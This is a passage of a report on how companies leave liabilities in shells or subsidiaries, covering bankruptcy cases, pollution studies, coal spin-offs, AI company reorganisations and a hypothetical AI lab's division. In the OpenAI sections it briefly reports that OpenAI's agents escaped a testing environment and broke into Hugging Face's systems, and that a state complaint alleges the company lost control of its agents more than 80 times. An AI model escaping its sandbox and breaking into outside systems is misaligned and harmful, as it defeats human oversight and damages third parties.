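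Swiss Re, Lexon and Ironshore, which had also issued bonds for Fieldwood, did worse. A surety that pays someone else's debt can normally take over the creditor's rights against the debtor, which lawyers call subrogation. The plan removed that right, and the bankruptcy court found that changing the plan would probably make the sale collapse, at a cost of about $350m. In *Swiss Re Corporate Solutions America Insurance Co. v. Fieldwood Energy III, L.L.C.* (Southwick, 2024), the appeals court rejected the insurers' appeal because they had failed to get the sale suspended while they appealed, and it did not decide whether removing the right was lawful.

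A surety cannot always pass the cost back to the earlier owners either. In August 2025 the same appeals court ruled against Lexon, which had sued Chevron and BP after the government used Lexon's bonds to pay for offshore clean-up. Liskow & Lewis, which represented the oil companies, says earlier owners who plug wells can accept the proceeds of such bonds to reduce their costs.

### When a duty to act becomes a debt

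The government had a strong position in the Fieldwood case because bankruptcy cannot easily turn a duty to plug a well into a sum of money. But a landlord whose tenant rejects the lease has only a claim for damages, which Congress can cap and a plan can reduce. In general, a duty to act counts as a claim in bankruptcy only if the person it is owed to could demand money when the company fails to perform.

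In *Ohio v. Kovacs*, the Supreme Court held that a clean-up order had become a debt once a receiver took over the site, but it limited that ruling. Whoever controlled the site still had to follow Ohio's environmental laws, and bankruptcy did not free Kovacs from the part of the order that barred him from polluting. Unlike Kovacs, a company that still has its factory and staff can do the clean-up itself.

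The federal appeals court in Chicago went further in a 2009 case about Apex Oil. Apex no longer had staff who could clean up an old refinery site, so it would have had to pay a contractor. The court still held that the clean-up duty survived Apex's bankruptcy, because the statute the government relied on did not let the government accept money instead.

A bankrupt company might still try to abandon the property, since the Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee managing its estate give up property that costs more than it is worth. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the trustee of a waste-oil company wanted to abandon two contaminated sites. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that he could not abandon them in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The Court called this exception narrow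 and said that it did not cover speculative future violations.

The automatic stay has a similar exception that lets a regulator keep enforcing health and safety rules against a bankrupt company, although the regulator generally has to wait with other creditors to collect money.

These rules help explain how much the government could demand from Fieldwood. Unplugged wells are an identified hazard, and the judge said he would have treated an environmental objection from the government as a veto of the plan. According to Southwick, the government held back largely because the plan assigned responsibility for more of the oil and gas assets. Bracewell (2023) says the plan would probably have failed if the Interior Department had withdrawn its approval.

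However, a trustee whom *Midlantic* bars from abandoning a leaking site may still be unable to pay for repairs. If FWE I had had no bonds or earlier owners behind it, the government could have won every argument about the company's duty and still had nobody to plug the wells.

### Guarantees, bonds and earlier owners

The landlords' guarantees and Apache's bonds were both promises to pay if someone else did not, but a division affected them differently. National Resilience's parent could move its guarantees to a shell because the parent was one of the companies being divided. Fieldwood could not move Zurich's promise, because Zurich was an outsider. A guarantee from inside the group protects a creditor when a subsidiary fails, but not when the whole group restructures, unless the contract says otherwise. The landlords could have asked for a clause forbidding divisions or a bank's letter of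 credit.

Hwang had no guarantee or bond, but his contract tied his payment to sales, and the company could not stop selling sockets without giving up more than half its revenue. He also knew exactly what he was owed and had a reason to spend four years in court over it. A promise to the public has no such creditor, so someone like a regulator has to enforce it.

Under federal law, Apache would have to pay to plug the wells it had sold to Fieldwood if Fieldwood failed, so it demanded security in 2013. It was also better placed than a government office to judge what plugging its own old wells would cost. The liability of earlier owners therefore had an effect years before the default, by giving the seller a reason to check whether the buyer could pay.

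The arrangement works only if an earlier owner has money. If a company drilled a well on a lease that nobody had held before, the government can rely only on that company, any co-owners and whatever bonds it required at the time.

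## What studies find when companies can leave liabilities in subsidiaries

Apache would have to plug its old wells if Fieldwood, their next owner, failed, so it had a reason to check that Fieldwood could pay. In theory, a company that can leave its obligations behind has less reason to be careful. Lawsuits don't reliably show whether or how often this happens, because they involve only the separations that creditors noticed and could afford to contest. Economists and law professors have studied the question using data on many companies, mostly polluters.

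### The argument over judgment-proof companies

A company is judgment-proof if someone can win a lawsuit against it and still collect nothing. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that American companies were making themselves judgment-proof. He compared liability to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot. A company that keeps its wealth out of reach of lawsuits can earn much the same profits as one that does not.

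Companies can limit what injured people can collect from them by borrowing against everything they own, by selling assets and leasing them back, or by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose a haulage company's only assets are $10m of lorries, and it owes a bank $10m secured on them. If the company closes, the bank takes the lorries, and a cyclist with a $5m judgment against the company for her injuries gets nothing.

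Another law professor, James J. White, replied in *Corporate judgment proofing* that balance sheets showed no evidence of companies using these techniques more, according to Steven Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*. White also thought that lenders and other contract creditors would make it impractical for a large business to operate this way.

White's evidence counts against the claim that companies were taking on large amounts of secured debt, but a group's consolidated balance sheet can't show whether it has moved injury claims into a shell. His reply also predates the first Texas two-step.

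In *Judgment proofing* (1999), Schwarcz drew a distinction that fits the later cases better, between deals among independent parties and deals among related ones. An independent buyer normally pays a fair price, but a parent can move assets between its own subsidiaries without any payment. Charles Mooney, in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, agreed that the danger was greater between related parties but thought existing law could deal with it. Tronox's creditors recovered billions under that law, but it took years.

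LoPucki was wrong if he meant that liability would soon disappear, since Johnson & Johnson has just offered $5.5bn to settle talc claims that three bankruptcies failed to remove. But many companies have the opportunity to shed liabilities. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2020) cites a count of more than 200,000 subsidiaries among 17,731 listed companies in 52 countries, or about 11 each. Companies also create subsidiaries for tax and financing reasons, so the count doesn't measure how many use them to avoid liability.

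### Small companies in hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposure to substances that cause disease decades later. The damages can be enormous, so a company has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the long delay gives it time to do so. A large manufacturer can stop doing the hazardous work and buy it from a small company. By the time workers fall ill, the small company may have no money or may no longer exist.

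American courts and legislatures changed liability rules in the early 1970s, which let Ringleb and Wiggins test whether companies avoid liability by moving hazardous work into small corporations. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that companies' disposal of hazardous work might be a significant problem.

The pattern fits their theory, but a count of new companies does not show why people founded them. Some may have been specialists that did the work better or more cheaply. Congress also created a federal workplace safety agency in 1970, so liability was not the only rule affecting dangerous work at the time. The number of small companies does not show that their workers were less safe.

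### Toxic emissions after the Bestfoods ruling

In a 2021 *Journal of Finance* study, Akey and Appel looked directly at how companies behaved, using the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The case concerned Superfund, the federal law that makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up, even after a site has closed. Clean-ups of the worst sites cost $43m on average.

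Before 1998, appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for pollution by a subsidiary that could not pay. Some courts held the parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others if it took part in running it. Elsewhere, a claimant had to pierce the corporate veil. In *Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests and held that a parent had to pay only if a court pierced the veil or if the parent had operated the polluting facility itself.

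The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some states and changed little in others. If a company owned one plant in California and another in Texas, its exposure fell for the California plant and stayed about the same for the Texas plant. Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed at the two kinds of plant. Their main tests compared plants with the same parent, so a change in the parent's finances or management could not easily explain a difference.

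The study uses reports that plants file with the EPA, covering 1994 to 2003 and 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. It focuses on ground pollution because Superfund clean-ups mainly address it.

| What Akey and Appel measured | Change where parents gained protection |
|---|---|
| Ground pollution, all subsidiaries | Up 5–9% |
| Ground pollution, subsidiaries of listed companies | Up about 17% |
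| Ground pollution, plants with no parent company | No clear change |
| Changes to the production process that reduce pollution | Down 15–17% |
| Output and employment | No clear change |
| Subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score | Up about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.3% |

The plants with no parent serve as a comparison because *Bestfoods* could not have protected them. If a local recession or a change in public attitudes had caused the increase, their emissions should have risen too. Subsidiaries' plants appear to have polluted more because they had become less likely to modify equipment or improve chemical processes in ways that prevent pollution. The output figures suggest that higher production was not the cause.

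Pollution rose mainly at subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. The theory predicts this, because a parent's protection from liability matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. Pollution also rose more where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel urge caution about these comparisons because the plants in the smaller groups differed in other ways.

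Investors may have noticed the benefit, since shares in the companies with the most plants in affected states gained roughly 1 per cent more than others in the days after the Supreme Court heard arguments. They did not gain when the court ruled, perhaps because investors had already guessed the outcome.

### How large was the effect on emissions?

Akey and Appel's 5 to 9 per cent figure is the change in the logarithm of one plus the pounds of ground pollution released, as a percentage of the average of that logarithm, so it isn't a 5 to 9 per cent increase in pounds. They added one because about 85 per cent of the observations reported no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm.

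The formula also gives small releases a lot of weight. Going from zero to 10 pounds raises a plant's measure by 2.4, while going from 40,000 to 50,000 pounds raises it by only 0.22.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran Akey and Appel's simplest regression on the original data. They reproduced the published estimate exactly, then tried other methods. They prefer Poisson regression, which models the average number of pounds directly and can handle zeros. The ranges below are approximate and based on their reported standard errors.

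| Method | Observations | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of one plus pounds (the original) | 501,259 | 0.047 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Logarithm of pounds, leaving out zeros | 61,510 | 0.119 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
| Poisson regression | 182,454 | −0.050 | −0.32 to 0.22 |

The Poisson estimate has the opposite sign, which is a serious problem for the claim that the ruling increased the total weight of pollution. But its range runs from a fall of about 27 per cent to a rise of about 25 per cent, so it is too imprecise to show that the ruling had no effect. Both results could be right if many plants released slightly more while the few that account for most of the weight did not. Cohn and colleagues did not rerun the tests that compare plants with the same parent.

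Other statisticians have since criticised both methods. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalysed 46 papers that relied on similar logarithms. After modest changes, 14 to 37 per cent of the estimates behind the papers' main claims gained or lost statistical significance. Akey and Appel had tried one such change, adding 1,000 pounds instead of one, and say it made no material difference. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, found that Poisson regression can perform poorly when data contain many zeros and vary unevenly, as emissions data do. They did not reanalyse the *Bestfoods* results.

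The decline in pollution prevention is better evidence about care than the emissions figure. Akey and Appel recorded only whether a plant had taken a preventive step, so the problems with logarithms do not arise. Before the ruling, plants in the affected states had been more likely to take such steps than plants elsewhere. The theory predicts this difference if liability encourages prevention, but the later decline may also reflect a return to normal after an unusually active period.

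### A ruling that made liabilities harder to escape

If protection from clean-up costs makes companies less careful, removing it should make them more careful. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) tests this with the Apex Oil case, starting from the first decision in 2008. After that decision, a company near bankruptcy could no longer expect to shed certain clean-up duties, so more of the cost would fall on its lenders and bondholders.

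Among companies that released the chemicals covered by the ruling and were close to bankruptcy, bond prices fell, loans became more expensive and pollution declined. Creditors who expected to bear the cost of pollution had a reason to press managers to prevent it. The ruling came during the financial crisis, which also raised borrowing costs and reduced industrial output. The result therefore depends on whether the crisis had the same effect on companies that released other chemicals.

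### Patriot Coal and the shedding of mining obligations

Federal law requires coal companies to restore land damaged by surface mining and to pay lifetime health benefits to miners, obligations that last long after a mine closes. In *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, Macey and Salovaara (2019) calculated from company filings and reorganisation agreements that four of the largest American coal companies shed almost $5.2bn of environmental and retiree obligations between 2012 and 2017.

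Peabody Energy started the pattern in 2007 by spinning off Patriot Coal. Patriot received 13 per cent of Peabody's coal reserves but 40 per cent of its healthcare obligations, along with $233m of clean-up costs. The next year Patriot took on 12 per cent of the assets of another producer, Arch Coal, and 97 per cent of its retiree and healthcare liabilities. By then Patriot was responsible for more than $2bn of obligations that Peabody and Arch had incurred. It went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015, which wiped out the old obligations.

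Peabody itself filed for bankruptcy in 2016 and moved hundreds of millions of dollars of environmental obligations to a subsidiary called Gold Fields, which became a liquidating trust. Gold Fields had about $6m of assets and almost $13bn of claims against it, including at least $745m for environmental damage. If its creditors had shared the assets in proportion to their claims, each would have received less than five cents for every $100 owed.

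These figures show that companies in one industry can shed obligations on a large scale, but they come from companies that failed, with no comparison group of companies that did not spin off their obligations. Coal demand was falling, so some of the companies might have defaulted anyway. The $5.2bn was 22 per cent of all the debt discharged, so lenders and other creditors gave up roughly $18bn. The uneven division of assets and obligations is stronger evidence than the total, because falling demand does not explain why Patriot started with a share of Peabody's healthcare obligations three times as large as its share of Peabody's coal.

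Some companies shed obligations without a spin-off. In *Selling Out*, Andrew Dawson describes coal companies that filed for bankruptcy to shed obligations to current and retired miners, and he questions whether bankruptcy should override labour law when a company is only selling its assets quickly. In 2019 a judge let Westmoreland Coal drop more than $300m of obligations to its workers, according to the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes. After another producer, Murray Energy, went bankrupt, Congress agreed to pay $10bn to rescue the miners' union's pension fund, The New Republic reported, so taxpayers bore part of the cost.

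Some scholars had proposed paying environmental claims first in bankruptcy. Macey and Salovaara reply that this priority helps little if the company has already moved its assets elsewhere. They would also give creditors longer to challenge transfers and require proof that a spun-off company can survive, though they do not think any of these measures would be enough alone. They also argue that bankruptcy pushes governments towards ordering companies to act, because such orders effectively come ahead of ordinary debts, while regulatory charges usually do not. Governments might therefore avoid charging companies for the harm they cause, even when that would be more efficient.

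### What the pollution studies can support

Companies that keep their liabilities don't always take care either. DuPont emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades, almost all of them before it created Chemours. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use DuPont to examine how lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation can all fail at once to deter a company.

The asbestos two-steps add little evidence about how much care companies take. CertainTeed had stopped making asbestos products decades before it divided, so the division could not have changed how it made them. But knowing that it could divide later might still influence a company that sells a risky product today.

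Together, the *Bestfoods* and Apex Oil studies make it likely that companies spend less on preventing harm when a thinly funded subsidiary or its creditors would bear the cost. Such a tendency was unusually easy to detect in this setting because plants reported their releases every year, a statute made somebody pay for the damage, and a court changed who had to pay on a known date. None of the studies covered software, so they give a reason to expect the same tendency in an AI developer but no estimate of its size.

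## AI companies whose model work moved to another company

AI companies have been moving model work between legal entities since at least 2024, although none is known to have used a divisional merger. Inflection and Character.AI licensed their models to larger companies that also hired their leading researchers. xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, and OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a new corporation. Nobody has shown that any of them did this to escape safety duties. But each reorganisation affected which company had the researchers and models, which had made the safety promises, and who could object if these were no longer the same company.

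### Inflection's promises after its researchers left

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses an AI start-up's models and hires its key staff without buying the company. The start-up continues to exist, and its debts, contracts and promises stay with it.

Inflection, a Californian start-up with a chatbot called Pi, was one of seven companies, including Microsoft, that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and to protect unreleased models from theft. These promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market.

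In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft paid about $650m in total, according to press reports. Inflection kept its models and its chatbot. Under a new chief executive it turned to selling AI software to businesses, and by the end of the year it had stopped trying to build the next generation of models.

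Inflection signed a second set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the team had left. The 16 signatories, again including Microsoft, each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Microsoft published one that month, but Inflection does not appear to have done so. It would have had little to put in one, since it no longer built the kind of model that the Seoul commitments covered.

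The public probably lost little, because the researchers went to a company that had made the same promises. If their new employer had signed neither document, the promises would not have applied to their work there, because the commitments covered companies rather than teams or models. Nobody had the power to enforce them.

A creditor of Inflection would also have struggled to bring a claim over its researchers' move to Microsoft. Fraudulent transfer law deals with a debtor's property, and a company does not own its employees. The licence was property, but Microsoft paid for it and Inflection could still use the models. Successor liability would be hard to establish because Inflection still existed and had received hundreds of millions of dollars.

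In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the transfer of Inflection's team and the licence together amounted to a merger that it could review. It then cleared the deal because it saw no realistic threat to competition. Its job was to protect competition, so it had no reason to ask who would keep Inflection's promises. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to safety obligations, treating a team's move and a licence together as a merger.

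### Character.AI and the lawsuit that named Google

Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 left more of the business in place. Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters and companions. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational AI at Google before leaving in 2021. Google rehired them, hired some of their research team and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models, reportedly for about $2.7bn. Character.AI kept the service, most of its staff and responsibility for its users. It planned to rely more on other companies' models.

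Two months later, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

Garcia's son died about six months before the deal, so Google could not be liable just for licensing the models or hiring the founders. Garcia argued that Google had helped create the product much earlier. She said that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and that Google had later supplied Character.AI with computing services. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had never designed or managed the app.

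In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google was liable for supplying a component of a defective product and helping to integrate it, and for aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not find Google liable. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

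So no court has decided whether a licence-and-hire deal can make the larger company answerable for the smaller one's product. Conway's ruling helps people injured by technology that the larger company helped make. It would help much less if, two years after the deal, a user were injured by a chatbot that Character.AI ran on someone else's models. The user would depend on Character.AI's own money for compensation, and much of what Google paid reportedly went to buy out Character.AI's investors. If Character.AI could not pay, its creditors might ask a court to undo those payments, as with the dividends in the Calder example.

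### xAI as a subsidiary of SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged in March 2025 with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, under a new holding company. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in early February 2026. The deal valued the enlarged group at about $1.25tn, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on company directors' liability.

SpaceX acquired xAI through a triangular merger rather than absorbing it. In this structure, the buyer typically sets up a temporary company to merge with the target, and the target survives as the buyer's subsidiary. Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* reports that Simon, a lawyer at the firm, said the target's earlier liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's, and that protecting shareholders from liability is a "key reason" to buy a business through a subsidiary.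 He was explaining a common structure, so his remark is not evidence of what SpaceX or xAI intended.

The merger kept xAI's obligations together with its business. In January 2026, just before the deal closed, California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexual images that people had made of others without their consent using Grok, xAI's model. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions the investigation. If the investigation led to a penalty, the state could collect from xAI, which still had its models and data centres. The state could not normally collect from SpaceX, but that was also true before the merger.

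The D&O Diary points out that the merger also made xAI's legal problems a matter for SpaceX's directors. That gives SpaceX a reason to supervise its subsidiary. The arrangement would start to resemble a Texas two-step only if SpaceX moved xAI's researchers, models or cash to another subsidiary and left the legal claims with xAI. Outsiders might not notice such a transfer quickly. Simon said SpaceX might not have to include xAI's accounts in the filings for its planned share sale if xAI was small enough relative to SpaceX under the SEC's rules.

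xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, before it merged with X, and a final version that August, months later than it had promised. It issued both in its own name. Buying xAI did not make SpaceX a party to the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed and SpaceX had not, and SpaceX would not be bound by its subsidiary's framework unless it adopted it.

Shareholders had the clearest right to object, but they were in a weak position. Musk controlled both companies, and the deal closed while both were private, which avoided the votes and disclosures that a public company would have needed. The D&O Diary adds that two companies formed in Nevada on 21 January 2026 helped carry out the merger. Nevada law generally holds directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law. xAI had also given up one obligation without a merger. It began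 in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which must consider the public as well as its shareholders, and dropped that status in 2024.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI's reorganisation was the only one of the four in which public officials required safety commitments in return for not objecting. They could do this because OpenAI began as a charity, founded in Delaware in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 the charity ran its commercial work through a subsidiary it controlled.

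A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorney general of its home state represents the people it is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also supervises charities that hold assets there.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let the commercial company run itself, while the nonprofit took a minority stake and paid for projects in health, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025 and completed a revised version on 28 October 2025. The commercial arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The nonprofit,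 now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of OpenAI Group.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, compared the old structure with the two plans in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
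| What the nonprofit controls | The management of the company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
| Special rights over AGI | Yes | None | None |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130bn, plus a right to more shares |

The attorneys general therefore won back much, but not all, of what the nonprofit would have lost under the first proposal. The Foundation's right to more shares also gives it a financial interest in rapid growth, because the right takes effect only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the Foundation's decisions about releasing models.

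### The safety undertakings and whom they bind

Bonta put his terms into a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware obtained similar ones. The main safety terms are:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
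- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors receive.
- The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

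The agreement has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit. It defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries, but a later clause limits the terms to the named parties, so the company that trains the models is probably not bound directly. That company's duties come from its own certificate of incorporation, its contract with the committee and the nonprofit's power to choose its directors. If the company ignored the committee, California's most obvious step under the agreement would be to sue the nonprofit in San Francisco for failing to enforce the nonprofit's rights.

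No term of the agreement binds a company that buys OpenAI's models. But OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, so the nonprofit could block such a sale. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own special rights as a shareholder.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires 21 days' notice of certain events, but a sale of material assets is not one of them. If OpenAI Group sold a major model to another company without a change in who controlled OpenAI Group, the nonprofit would have to approve the sale, but the state might learn of it only at one of its regular meetings with OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors would still owe duties to its mission, so the state could challenge a bad sale, though probably after it had happened.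 Even when notice is required, the agreement gives the attorney general time to go to court but no clear power to block the company's plans.

The nonprofit could also weaken the arrangement if its board decided to give up its special class of shares. The nonprofit would then lose its power to appoint directors and approve asset sales.

In its Charter, OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it. The agreement requires the company to publish the Charter, a weaker duty than following it. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would bind the company legally only if OpenAI added it to the certificate of incorporation.

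### How the nonprofit has used its powers

The Foundation resembles a shell company in that it has safety duties while another company has the researchers and the models. But its stake was worth close to $200bn by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so it could easily pay for supervision. Money would not help much if the company withheld information or the Foundation's directors were reluctant to intervene.

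OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit boards have almost the same members. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts warned that the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. The agreement with California required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, his appointment brought the number of nonprofit-only directors to two out of 11.

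Some evidence suggests the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. Nobody has published the details.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI had warning signs for weeks, and that nobody outside the company knows what the committee was told. It also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to supervising the company. These conclusions come from campaigners who opposed the restructuring, and the committee might have known more than it disclosed. But the attack shows that a power to halt releases may come too late to prevent harm, because OpenAI was still testing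 its models when it happened.

Not For Private Gain also points to a change that needed no new company. OpenAI has had a detailed safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, for years. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower one to comply with state and European rules. For example, only the older framework includes a promise to stop further development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer one. OpenAI can therefore have a voluntary pledge that is broader than its legal obligation.

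### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38m in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company and its leaders, claiming they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. His case tested whether a donor could enforce founding promises that the attorneys general had chosen to negotiate over.

In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said Musk's challenge depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use money for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to block OpenAI's plan if they had, but that he would have no standing to challenge it if they had not. OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no standing in any case because he had given the money through an intermediary rather than directly. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 and sent the case to trial, according to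 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The ruling gives future donors some help, but she decided only that the evidence was good enough for a trial.

After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. It never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's charitable trust claim, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The American Bazaar.

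The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had made a binding promise, whether it had broken one, or whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. The verdict shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a gradual change. OpenAI set up its commercial subsidiary in 2019, took large investments in the following years and changed its structure again in 2025. A donor who waits to see whether the mission survives may run out of time, while one who sues early may not yet be able to prove a breach. The judge in the Tronox case avoided a similar problem by treating several transactions as one plan, but that did not happen here.

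Members of the public are in a worse position than Musk because they donated nothing and have only the attorneys general to act for them. The attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, did not face Musk's timing problem because they negotiated their terms before the recapitalisation closed.

### California's suit against both companies

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and gave investigators little beyond public documents. It also claims OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

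Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

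Because the state is suing under these laws, it does not have to prove that the 2025 agreement binds OpenAI Group, and it can seek an order against the company that runs the tests. It has also sued the Foundation, so neither company can avoid the case by arguing that the duty belonged to the other.

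## Could a frontier developer leave its safety obligations in a shell?

California could sue both OpenAI companies because it relied on laws that apply to every business. Many of a frontier developer's other obligations are narrower. Some apply to whoever trains or releases a model, and others only to the company that made a promise or caused an injury. A division would affect these obligations in different ways, which are easiest to see with a hypothetical company.

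Suppose OldLab, a Texas company, trains frontier AI models and had revenue of $4bn in 2027. On 1 March 2028 it divides. A new company, NewLab, takes the staff, the computing contracts, the customers, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and some cash. These assets are worth $30bn in total. OldLab survives as a shell with $200m and no staff. The same parent owns both companies, and NewLab signs no funding agreement.

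OldLab had four obligations when it divided, and the plan of division leaves them all with the shell. Patients were claiming $2bn because attackers had used an OldLab model to shut down hospital computers. OldLab owed California $5m in penalties. It had promised the state's attorney general that it would not release a model until an outside safety board approved. It had also pledged in its published safety framework to stop training any model that could help design a biological weapon until strong safeguards were in place. The table also lists the duties that AI statutes impose, which no plan of division can assign.

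| Obligation | Does it follow the work to NewLab? | Who could enforce it | By what law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claims | Yes, up to the value NewLab received, if the patients sue in time | The patients | Fraudulent transfer and successor liability |
| Penalties already owed | Yes, on the same terms | The state | The same |
| Duties under AI statutes | Yes, once NewLab trains a large model | State attorneys general and the European Commission | The statutes |
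| Undertaking to the attorney general | Only if its terms or a court order reach successors | The attorney general | Contract law, or the court's power over its own orders |
| Published safety framework | No, unless NewLab adopts it | Nobody | None |

### Injury claims and penalties

The patients are in much the same position as the claimants against Calder. OldLab can pay them about ten cents on the dollar, so they need to recover the other $1.8bn from NewLab. Their constructive fraud case is just as strong, and the Texas no-transfer rule is as weak a defence for NewLab as for New CertainTeed.

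If NewLab had only hired OldLab's researchers, as Microsoft hired Inflection's, the patients could have pursued only the weights, the contracts and the cash. Weights lose value quickly as better models appear, but the uniform act generally values property at the date of the transfer, so the patients could ask for what the weights were worth in March 2028. If the case lasted as long as Tronox's, though, NewLab might have spent its cash on computing by the end.

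If a model that NewLab releases injures someone, that person can sue NewLab directly. Claims over models that OldLab released before the division are harder. Suppose OldLab let anyone download the weights of one model in 2027, and an attacker uses a copy in 2033. NewLab had no part in the release. The victims have a claim against whatever remains of OldLab's $200m, but the ordinary four-year limit on challenging the division ran out in 2032. They could argue that NewLab is a mere continuation of OldLab, but NewLab would answer that OldLab still exists.

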